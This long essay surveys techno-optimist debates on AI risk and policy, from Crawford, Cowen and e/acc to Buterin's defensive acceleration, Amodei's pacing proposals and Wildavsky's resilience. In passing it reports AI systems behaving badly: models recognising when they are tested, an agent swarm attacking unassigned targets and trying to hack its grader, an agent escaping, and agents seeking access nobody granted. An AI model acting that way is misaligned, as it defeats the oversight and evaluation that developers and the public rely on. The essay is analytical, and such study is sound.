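On policy, he wanted companies to test models thoroughly before release, monitor them afterwards and plan safeguards in advance. He also wanted better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, whatever their cause. He opposed licences for chips or training runs, and any new agency whose approval AI systems would need before release. Collier had no fixed position, but she thought aviation showed that a competent regulator can be good for an industry. She also admitted that the anti-nuclear movement of the 1970s had grown out of reasonable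 fears but produced terrible policy, and that people worried about AI could easily make the same mistake.

Crawford wants society to recover a bold vision of the future, and blames part of the recent stagnation on public attitudes. Collier questions the history behind this, arguing that electrification, cars, plastics and radio mostly date from the 1880s to the 1930s, when many people were frightened by how fast life was changing. If she is right, people can be anxious about technology and still invent a great deal of it.

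### Safety as an achievement

Crawford set out his view of safety most fully in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a book he finished serialising in his newsletter, *The Roots of Progress*, in October 2025. He calls his attitude solutionism, which means accepting that progress causes real problems, including "rogue AI", and setting out to solve them. In the chapter *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, he argues that safety is part of progress and so doesn't have to be traded against it. Testing delays a drug, for example, but people want drugs for their health, and an unsafe drug doesn't serve that purpose.

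Crawford's main example is electricity. People expected it to prevent fires by replacing candles and oil lamps, but at first it caused more. By the early 1890s insurers had traced the problem to bad wiring and appliances, and sponsored Underwriters' Laboratories to test products. By 1923 its engineers had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance. In the Asterisk dialogue, Crawford compared METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to Underwriters' Laboratories.

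The comparison is encouraging about who might test AI, but an AI is harder to test than a toaster. A toaster catches fire in a laboratory for the same reasons as in a kitchen, but an AI can behave differently when it recognises a test. Insurers could also learn from many fires, which would be impossible if the first major AI failure destroyed civilisation.

Another difficulty, which Crawford's chapter on drugs illustrates, is that safety tests can take a long time to develop. A 1938 law made American companies test drugs for safety before selling them, but the methods still had to be worked out. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent about two decades determining how many animals to use, of which species and for how long, and published their guidelines in 1959. Crawford is right that safety needs this kind of technical work as well as laws. But if learning to test AI takes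 as long, very capable systems may arrive before we know how to test them.

The history also fits awkwardly with his views on regulation. The toxicologists he admires worked for an agency that decides whether companies may sell a drug, the kind of power he doesn't want anyone to have over AI. Clean-air laws forced car companies to begin an intense search for ways to cut smog. By the early 1980s, they had cut emissions of nitrogen oxides by 76% and of carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by 96% from 1960s levels. Crawford could reply that a limit on exhaust fumes leaves engineers free to find their own solution, while an official who must be satisfied that an AI is safe can block it indefinitely. That is a reason to choose rules carefully, but he would still be conceding that engineers sometimes need rules to make them act.

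Crawford expects people to address risks before a disaster more often than they used to. In 1937 an untested medicine killed more than 100 people. In 1975 biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments while the technique was still confined to the laboratory, and met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. Crawford sees the safety tests that AI companies run before releasing a model as part of the same trend. But AI companies, unlike the biologists, can't stop for a few months without losing a market worth billions.

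### Crawford on AI in 2026

Crawford has become more impressed by AI since he wrote about the car. In a March 2026 essay on The Roots of Progress, he describes being "addicted" to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which he used to build a to-do app and an arithmetic game for his daughter. He thought it was obvious by then that AI was "going to change the world". He expects people to move into management and eventually governance, directing teams of AI agents that do the work.

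His experience with the agents fits his philosophy. He found that they skipped basic precautions such as automated tests, so he taught them better practices, and the results improved. But he noticed the problem because his app became buggy, and if a system had a hidden aim, its users might see no such sign.

Crawford doesn't dismiss that danger. In February he discussed Anthropic research suggesting that powerful AI might fail more like an industrial accident than like a machine relentlessly pursuing the wrong goal. He thought people had underrated such accidents, but he doubted that the finding would hold as AI improved, because a more coherent system would be better at pursuing a wrong goal. He concluded that the "classic misalignment scenario" was no less worrying than before.

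The same digest reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of misalignment, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was in a test. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to do for AI what Underwriters' Laboratories did for wiring. Crawford also reprinted a warning about advanced AI from METR's Chris Painter, who said, "We are not prepared." Painter feared that capabilities were growing faster than people's ability to measure them, and that no company could gain much by stopping alone. Crawford still proposes to solve the problem, but these reports make it harder to assume that the solution will come in time.

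### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

Cowen has less patience with the AI-risk argument. He explained why in a spring 2023 essay on Marginal Revolution, which The Free Press republished as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He argued that most living Americans have known only an unusual period in which their country dominated much of the world and technology changed little, and that AI was about to end that period. In his view, nobody could foresee the results, just as nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw what printing would bring. He acknowledged that the printing press contributed to religious wars and spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but argued that anyone replaying history would still choose to have it.

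Cowen therefore recommended "radical agnosticism". He argued that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely, and that people who argue about such scenarios at length talk themselves into pessimism because destruction is easier to imagine than the ways a society holds together. He concluded that "we should take the plunge", since keeping things as they were wasn't an option. If instability was coming anyway, he reasoned, people might as well get the benefits of AI, which could also help with other existential risks, and Americans had better build it before China did.

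Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would be reassured by not knowing what it would do.

Alexander tried three ways to improve Cowen's argument. The first was that inventions have a good record, because about a hundred major ones since the start of farming haven't killed everyone. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent human species has replaced an older one about a dozen times, and the older one died out each time. Neither record shows which comparison is right. The second was that extinction is just one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. By that reasoning, anyone could lower the risk just by thinking of more outcomes. The third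 was that Cowen might think people should ignore a danger until someone proves it, a rule that misled doctors early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

These objections refute the inference that we are safe because we don't know what AI will do. Alexander's own rule is less convincing. He wrote that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, but the result depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. Extinction gets a half if the options are extinction and survival, but a third if they are extinction, enslavement and prosperity. He found the same problem in counting a hundred outcomes. He based his actual estimate of 33% on years of thinking about the question, not on this rule.

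He also left Cowen's best point unanswered, which is that if refusing AI is as unpredictable as building it, uncertainty alone is no reason to refuse. But uncertainty is no reason to hurry either, so Cowen needs other grounds for thinking the plunge is the better gamble. Cowen predicts "immense benefits" and says that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, but those predictions are inconsistent with radical agnosticism. People could also build AI more slowly and learn on the way.

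Cowen's objection to AI worriers is partly political. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) summarises his complaint that they are too ready to reduce freedom and empower the state because of an uncertain risk. He has remained unconvinced, and The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him as saying he has "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world". Meanwhile, he has grown more excited about AI. In April 2025 he wrote that OpenAI's o3 model already seemed to him to be artificial general intelligence. Crawford's digest reports that when OpenAI and Anthropic announced several new products in February 2026, including a link between GPT-5 and an automated biology laboratory, Cowen said it would "go down as some kind of turning point".

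### Safety work inside the movement

Other members of the movement draw different conclusions. One member's essay, *The Crux*, answers Crawford's question by conceding most of the argument to the people worried about extinction. The benefits of faster growth come from compounding, which takes decades. If AI is about to make growth explode, nobody needs a movement to raise the growth rate, and if AI is about to kill everyone, raising it is pointless. So the movement "only truly makes sense" if human-level AI is a long way off. Cowen guesses that civilisation might last another 600 or 700 years, which is long enough for growth to compound but far short of the distant future that Bostrom cares about.

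This goes too far, because AI won't by itself grant planning permission for houses or approve a nuclear plant. But it does weaken the case for hurrying AI in particular, because the movement began with a worry about stagnation, and Crawford's account of AI describes the opposite.

James Pethokoukis, who calls himself pro-growth, doubts that the explosion is coming. In *Superintelligence soon* (2026), he writes that even readers who accept the technological argument of a scenario called AI 2040 should find its economics weak. Without an explosion, society would have more time to adjust, though an AI could become dangerous before it raised GDP much.

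The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney founded in 2022, works on speed and safety together. It wants the government to approve data centres and power plants faster. Its 2025 collection *The Launch Sequence* also proposes security projects that companies might not take on by themselves. One would use AI to rewrite vulnerable open-source software, and another would fund teams to look for hidden malicious behaviour in AI models. Stapp spoke at the 2025 Progress Conference, which Crawford hosted, so these proposals come from the core of the movement.

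Some people who don't expect a catastrophe also fund safety work. Cowen has funded alignment research through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme, because he thinks people should try to improve AI as they do every other technology. Conversely, Collier noted that Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in effective altruism, paid for work on innovation policy. She and Crawford both like far-ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in the air. Her friends in effective altruism wanted them as a defence against engineered pandemics, while Crawford wanted them because ordinary respiratory diseases make so many people ill.

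The Institute for Progress's security projects make sense only if people can identify some of AI's dangers early enough to fund particular defences, and Cowen doubts that anyone can. Crawford thinks people sometimes can, and he would probably support most of the projects. He disagrees with the more worried members of the movement about who should act on a warning. He tells researchers at the frontier that "it is up to you to judge when it is ready", while people who want public programmes or binding rules don't think the companies' own judgement is enough.

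## Accelerate everything, accelerate defences, or slow the frontier

Since 2022, self-described techno-optimists have given AI developers three kinds of advice. Accelerationists tell them to go as fast as they can. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants technologies that protect people to advance fastest. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic promise abundance but now also ask for limits on their own industry. Each kind of advice is wise only if certain assumptions about AI are true.

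### Verdon's e/acc

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began online as a retort to effective altruism. One of its founding texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, came out in July 2022 under the pseudonyms Beff Jezos and bayeslord. In December 2023, *Forbes* identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, e/acc caught the attention of venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, while its aims were still vague.

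The *Notes* start from thermodynamics. They argue that the universe favours matter that is good at capturing energy and using it to preserve and copy itself, as living things do. They describe intelligence as a faster way of finding energy, and capitalism as a larger form of intelligence, because it moves resources to the organisations that use them best. They conclude that people should speed this process up and follow the "will of the universe".

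The physics doesn't support that conclusion, because a tendency in nature isn't a reason to assist it. One reader replied with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because her body would make good compost for younger organisms.

Jezos and bayeslord make a better case against regulation. They argue that regulators see only part of an economy and have to work with models simple enough for people to understand, and that corruption at the top of a hierarchy damages everything below it. So they prefer many competing experiments. They cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which in their summary is that a population's average fitness changes in proportion to how much fitness varies among its members. A rule that makes every company work the same way would remove the variety that improvement depends on.

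Natural selection eliminates the less fit while the rest of the population survives. A careless AI company can likewise go bankrupt without hurting its rivals, but an AI that escaped everyone's control would end the competition for careful companies too. The objection to central control also applies to a superintelligence that ran the world, since no form of control would be more centralized. Verdon's best reply is that competition would stop any one system from gaining that much power, as Robin Hanson argued in his 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

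The *Notes* also profess "no particular allegiance" to biological life, and Verdon calls himself a post-humanist. He and bayeslord expect conscious machines to out-compete unconscious ones, so something of value would survive even if machines replaced people. Their only support for this is the claim that evolution would favour consciousness. Someone who shares both views could support e/acc without thinking human extinction unlikely. Anyone who wants humanity to survive needs a different argument for acceleration, and Andreessen tried to supply one.

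### Andreessen's two essays

Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023), he called the fear that AI will decide to kill people a category error. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people build and own, with no more will of its own than a toaster. Like Steven Pinker, he pointed out that AI did not evolve to fight for survival.

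The agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 had no such evolutionary history either. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the program that graded their work, and some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. They evidently could do harm without a will to live. Andreessen could fairly answer that people stopped them and nobody was hurt.

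Andreessen's second argument was that sincere believers in the danger of AI were helping large companies obtain rules that would keep out start-ups and open-source developers. He borrowed the idea from the economist Bruce Yandle's account of Prohibition, in which Baptists wanted to ban alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers wanted a ban because they could profit from it. Paperwork does burden small firms more than large ones. But only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a law could apply only to them, though it would still make it harder for a newcomer to join them.

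"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" followed in October. Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". Max More had made a similar case against delay without calling such deaths murder. Both arguments assume that faster AI would save more people than it endangered, which advocates of the AI-risk argument doubt.

Andreessen's manifesto draws openly on older optimists. Its list of "patron saints" includes Julian Simon, Matt Ridley, Ray Kurzweil and Beff Jezos. Jones (2023) quotes its prediction that the world's population could "quite easily expand to 50 billion people or more", which echoes Simon's belief that more people bring more ideas. But Simon thanked people who warned against real trouble, while Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign to demoralise society. Simon also fits awkwardly beside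 Jezos, because Simon valued human minds above every other resource and Jezos's e/acc movement is indifferent to whether minds are human.

Neither Verdon nor Andreessen has softened his position much. Verdon argues that alarm about AI helps governments and a few companies centralise power. His company, Extropic, designs chips intended to run AI on far less energy. In November 2026 he signed the MisAnthropic Statement alongside people who fear extinction. Andreessen's firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI rules, in August 2025. On 1 January 2026 the firm reposted a 2023 conversation in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) defend the manifesto.

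For someone who cares about human survival, accelerating everything is wise only if AI's failures stay small enough for customers, competitors and courts to correct. Failures would stay that small if AI remained a tool, or if many systems of similar strength kept one another in check. The clumsiness of regulation would not be enough to justify accelerating everything, because clumsy regulation can still be better than none when the alternative is extinction.

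In the June essay, Andreessen also asked what evidence would prove the fear of AI wrong and how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone. These were good questions, and in 2023 hardly any company had a clear answer.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin responded to the manifesto in November 2023 with an essay, "My techno-optimism". He agreed with Andreessen about the benefits of technology and the harm that delay usually does, but made an exception for AI. He argued that most inventions that go wrong leave survivors who can recover, whereas a hostile superintelligence might leave none, and even a colony on Mars might not be safe from it.

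His alternative, defensive acceleration (d/acc), starts from the balance between attack and defence. If attacking is cheap and defending is expensive, people have to live under a strong protector or in fear of their neighbours. Where defence is easier, they can live in peace without giving anyone so much power. Buterin's example was Switzerland, whose mountains helped its people to govern themselves. He wanted inventors to create the same advantage elsewhere, in four areas:

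- Physical defence, such as infrastructure that keeps working when a war or disaster cuts off supplies.
- Biological defence, such as air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, better vaccines and tests that detect a new disease early.
- Cyber defence, such as secure hardware and software that programmers have mathematically proved to be free of certain faults.
- Defence against deception, such as Community Notes, a system on Twitter in which users who normally disagree can attach corrections to a post.

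The last two also reflect Buterin's distrust of central power. A censor can protect people from lies, but someone must have the power to choose the censor. Community Notes shows a correction only when people with different views rate it as helpful, so nobody has to trust a single authority. Buterin also didn't want one company or a world government in charge of AI, and Verdon agrees with him on that.

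In "d/acc: one year later" (January 2025), Buterin accepted that superintelligence might arrive before these defences were ready, and he considered two further measures. The first was liability, which he wanted to apply to people who do harm with AI. He also discussed applying it to companies that develop or supply AI. He also included the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give companies a reason to secure poorly protected servers.

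If liability wasn't enough, he favoured a way of cutting the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI machines would contain a chip that needed fresh digital signatures from three international bodies every week. The same signatures would unlock every machine, so the three bodies couldn't favour one country's computers over another's. If any of them refused to sign, all the machines would stop. Ordinary consumer devices would be exempt.

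Such a pause would be hard to set up, because governments would have to agree on it and manufacturers would have to install the chips before anyone needed them. Its effect might also wear off. If better methods tripled what each chip could do every year, they would make up for a 90% cut in about two years. Buterin wanted the pause to last only a year or two, and thought people who had recognised an emergency could get far more done in that time than usual.

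### Whether defence can stay ahead

Defence has its best chance in software. A company can search its own code with the same AI an attacker would use, and it can start before the product goes on sale. Each fault it fixes is gone for everyone who installs the update. But many hospitals and water companies run old software for years, and an attacker needs only one unfixed fault. In a policy statement, OpenAI cites Greg Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which the most advanced AI can help defenders. OpenAI also expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach the same level and become widely available.

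Defenders in software can have a head start, but its value depends on how quickly they use it. This is uncomfortable for Buterin, who likes open-source software because it spreads power. If a small hospital can use an open model to protect itself, a criminal can use the same model to attack.

In biology the attacker has the advantage at first. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but no regulator in Britain or the United States authorised a Covid vaccine until December. A new pathogen can spread around the world faster than that. Air filters and ultraviolet lamps are a good example of what d/acc can do. They work on germs that nobody has identified yet, so people can install them years before an attack.

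Neither example involves an enemy more intelligent than the defenders. Good locks and filters would force a hostile AI to find another route, and would keep a system only slightly more capable than people from taking the easy ones. They would do much less against a system that could invent routes nobody had thought of, or one that people had already put in charge of their factories and power stations. D/acc is wise if the main danger comes from human attackers or from AI that isn't far ahead of its defenders, and if there is time to build the defences. In proposing a pause, Buterin concedes that there might not be enough time.

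Supporting d/acc requires less agreement about AI risk than supporting either of the other two programmes. A person who thinks extinction from AI is nonsense can still want secure software and clean air. Andreessen's June 2023 essay recommended that governments and companies use AI to strengthen society's defences, so he and Buterin could support many of the same projects.

### Amodei's change of pace

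Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote one of the best-known descriptions of what AI could do for people. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), he imagined AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and predicted that it could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten. He allowed for some of Pinker's doubts about intelligence. He didn't expect AI to transform the world overnight, because experiments take time, data can be scarce and people resist change.

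His next long essay, "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), was about the dangers, and criticised both "doomerism" and the dismissal of risk. He thought people were "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Semafor, his fears included AI seizing power by itself and being misused by autocrats and makers of biological weapons. He wanted research on safe AI, transparency rules and controls on chip exports to China, but he also wanted democracies to move fast enough to stay ahead.

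By September he thought that safety research alone could no longer keep up. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this was because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

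Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Without the evaluators, a company could promise to slow down and then carry on in private.

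He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them for signs of danger was like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. This assumes that today's models resemble superintelligence more closely than the models of 2023 resembled today's. If they don't, the extra time might produce excellent methods for controlling systems that would soon be obsolete.

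In November he described what Anthropic was already doing and asked for a law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances the frontier and using it to improve later ones. He proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

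These waits matter most if AI research becomes very fast. A 14-day wait hardly affects a company that takes six months to produce each model. But if machines could design and train a successor in a day, the same wait would limit the company to about 24 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would limit it to four. Even four might be too many if each were a large improvement, so the law would also need a way to measure how capable a model was.

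### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's reply

OpenAI published its own proposal on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says “entirely automating everything is not the future we want”* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called earlier in the year for an international body that could slow development if necessary. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman, the company's president, argue that human empowerment is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it exceeds people.

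They want companies to agree on a series of capability limits and to pass each one only after showing they have adequate safeguards. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people themselves became more capable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped.

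They suggest perplexity as a measure, which Pachocki had recommended the week before. A language model first learns by predicting text. It gives a probability to every possible next word, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is the average penalty, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10, which means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

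A limit on perplexity would catch some progress that a limit on computing power would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Tenobrus of METR, who points out that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computers more efficiently. A better-designed model can do more with the same number of chips, and the improvement would show up in its perplexity. Buterin's pause, which cuts only hardware, would not affect that kind of progress.

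Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomes the idea of a shared measure and calls loss an excellent research tool. But he writes that a limit based on loss would have drawbacks that a complete system of limits would need to make up for. The loss score comes from the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches a model to write code and solve problems, so a company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable with more reinforcement learning.

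A limit on perplexity alone could be seriously flawed, because it could push companies towards reinforcement learning, the stage of training that worries Paul Christiano and is most likely to produce agents that seek power. A workable limit would also have to include tests of what the finished model can do, and some models can tell when they are being tested.

These proposals are still the first serious attempt by large companies to answer Andreessen's question about the danger zone. Altman and Brockman say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. As Constantin notes, they don't say where it should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits" in a commentary on it, *People must remain in control of the future*. That is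 a fair description of the proposal until somebody specifies the threshold, but it is too harsh on the principle, since a limit that rises only when safety improves could still stop a company for years.

### The charge of racing while warning

Many critics doubt that anyone should take this advice from people who are building the technology they fear. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, so an agreement that slowed everyone equally would help preserve its lead. OpenAI faces similar doubts. Fortune (2026) reports that critics contrasted the company's policy ideas with its executives' support for Leading the Future, the committee that Andreessen's firm helped launch, and names Brockman as the committee's biggest donor.

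In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk from AI isn't fixed and that careful developers can make it small. He rejects the picture of developers rolling "grim cosmic dice". He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He says being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but admits that it also speeds up everyone else.

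This is plausible for practices that take little effort and that recruits can see from outside, such as publishing a report on risks. A rival seems less likely to give up months of progress to attract recruits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its own standard of safety is "still woefully inadequate". He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, as Amodei partly concedes.

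Amodei also argues that abstaining wouldn't help, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is evidence that he means what he says, but six weeks is a small part of the year or two he thinks alignment research needs, which is why he wants governments to bind his competitors too.

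This programme is wise only if superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify limits but manageable enough that a year or two of extra work could make it safe. The companies must also be able to recognise the dangerous level before they pass it, and their rivals, including those in China, must agree to wait or be far enough behind. Finally, by taking part, Anthropic and OpenAI must do more to make AI safe than to speed it up. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders could hold it to that promise more easily if it said in advance what evidence would convince it.

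## Resilience: whether society can learn from its mistakes with AI

Accelerationists expect people to correct AI's failures after they happen, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic now want limits in place beforehand. Political scientists debated the same choice decades ago over the dangers of chemicals, drugs and nuclear power. Aaron Wildavsky of the University of California, Berkeley, took the optimists' side in *Searching for Safety* (1988), arguing that taking risks usually makes life safer.

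### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The book opens with two ways of managing risk: "trial and error, and trial without error" (quoted in *Carrying the Fire*, an essay about the book). Under trial and error, people try something, find out what goes wrong and change it. Under trial without error, nobody may try anything until someone has shown that it will do no serious harm.

Wildavsky linked trial without error to anticipation, in which a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers. He preferred resilience, the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear. Reason magazine's *Resilience vs. Anticipation* quotes a passage in which he gives banning a drug as an example of anticipation. An innovative drug industry, by contrast, makes a society resilient because it can produce medicines for diseases nobody foresaw.

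Most dangers are hard to predict, so a government that relies on predicting them spends money guarding against many that never arrive and has less left for the ones that do. Wealth helps against almost any danger, because a rich country can use its hospitals, engineers and savings to respond to a flood or a new disease without having predicted either. People are also safer when companies use different methods, because a hidden flaw in one method hurts only some companies and everyone can compare the results.

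Safety rules can also backfire. According to Contemporary Thinkers, Wildavsky argued that if a government bans a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, manufacturers may replace it with one that people know much less about. He thought most improvements in medicine and manufacturing had come from trial and error, and that a rule requiring today's safest practice stops people from finding a safer one. Max More's proactionary principle relies on similar reasoning.

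In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within days, Wildavsky (1979) denied in a letter headed *Trial Without Error* that the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". The accident released little radiation, and American nuclear operators set up an institute that year to share what each plant learned. Because the accident was small enough to learn from, it is weak evidence about whether society could learn from errors that might be enormous.

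Although Wildavsky preferred resilience, he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, imagined people with so little confidence in their institutions or surroundings that they thought the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. Such people would "need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". Wildavsky doubted that modern life was that fragile. But concerned optimists think advanced AI would make it that fragile, and they can accept nearly everything in his book and still want anticipation for AI.

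### Errors that leave no survivors

In an essay for the IEET, the institute that James Hughes and Nick Bostrom founded, the sociologist Steve Fuller denies that such a case exists. He argues that people aren't powerful enough to build a weapon that could kill everyone, and that they can recover from the errors that come with ordinary scientific progress.

Bostrom takes the opposite view in a 2002 paper. He lists the disasters that shaped people's habits for dealing with danger, including poisonous foods, car accidents, earthquakes, smallpox, the Chernobyl nuclear accident and two world wars. Each kind killed some people, but others survived and could work out what had gone wrong. After an existential catastrophe, he writes, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." He concludes that people have to foresee such catastrophes and act before experiencing one.

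By definition, society can't learn from its own extinction. But that doesn't mean a fatal error with AI would come before any survivable ones that people could learn from. Fuller and Bostrom could both be right about most technologies and still disagree about which kind of error would come first with AI.

In 2019 Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes his description of a black ball as a technology that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom's main example of a black ball comes from an imagined world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In the real world a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to produce.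 Physicists didn't arrange this, and they couldn't have known it before they studied fission.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* sets out the hypothesis that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing what nearly everyone forbids, and no world authority can make states cooperate. Leaving this condition might require surveillance on a scale that would alarm Wildavsky, and Bostrom acknowledged that such powers could themselves lead to tyranny.

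Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of the world's population, or an equally bad economic collapse. Most people would survive a disaster at that threshold, so after some black balls, many people would be left to learn from what happened. Inventions also come out of the urn all at once, whereas AI arrives as a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last. People can examine each model before building the next. The urn describes AI better if one model turns out to be much more capable than the one before it.

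### The record of failed predictions

Sceptical optimists often point out that people have predicted doom many times before. The famines Paul Ehrlich predicted didn't come, and neither did the nanotechnological war that Eliezer Yudkowsky once planned around. A fair version of this argument is that clever and well-informed people have repeatedly made the mistake of tracing a danger forward in detail while leaving out what others would do about it. Something terrible could still happen, but a new forecast of the same kind deserves some suspicion before anyone checks its details. In a 1979 letter, Wildavsky also argued that real dangers were unlikely to have increased so quickly in so many areas at once, so the rise in alarm probably had more to do with the psychology of the people who were alarmed than with the dangers themselves.

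One weakness of the argument is that no observer can record the extinction of their own species. Suppose a thousand planets each develop a technology that has a 90% chance of killing everyone. Historians on the hundred or so surviving planets would all find that no invention had ever caused their extinction, and some might conclude that inventions are safe. Survivors see a clean record whether the danger was large or small. Some philosophers reply that survival is still some evidence that the danger was small, since a person is more likely to be alive to ask the question if it was.

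This problem affects only a small part of the record. Famines and wars leave survivors, so people could check most of the failed predictions, and the forecasters really were wrong. If inventions often came close to killing everyone, some would have killed half of humanity, and none has. That is reassuring about dangers that come in every size, like epidemics, but less so about an AI takeover, which might either fail early or succeed completely.

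The record is also short. Suppose people have made about a hundred major inventions. If each had carried a 3% chance of ruin, the chance of avoiding ruin throughout would have been only about 5%. At 1% each, it would have been 37%, so the record is only weak evidence against a risk of that size. Another hundred inventions at 1% each would bring a 63% chance of ruin.

The conclusion also depends on which earlier cases count as similar. Forecasts that raw materials would run out have a very poor record. Epidemiologists warned of a pandemic for decades, through several false alarms, and then Covid-19 killed millions. Earlier warnings about AI are another possible comparison. People who worried about AI predicted that capable agents would cheat on tests and seek access nobody had given them, and in 2026 some agents did both.

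Nobody has a neutral way to choose among these comparisons. The failed predictions are a good reason to start with a low estimate of the risk from any new danger, but specific evidence about that danger should then count for more than the past failures.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply something close to Wildavsky's outlook to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing products and getting people to adopt them each have their own speed limits. They therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, which would give people time to make mistakes and respond. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent and reject scenarios in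 which AI suddenly takes off. They recommend resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor call this their median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it. But someone could agree that AI will most likely be normal and still put a 10% chance on losing control of it, which would justify a great deal of caution. They reply that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. How strong this reply is depends on the measure. A world licensing regime for AI could do serious damage, but requiring companies to report accidents would do very little harm.

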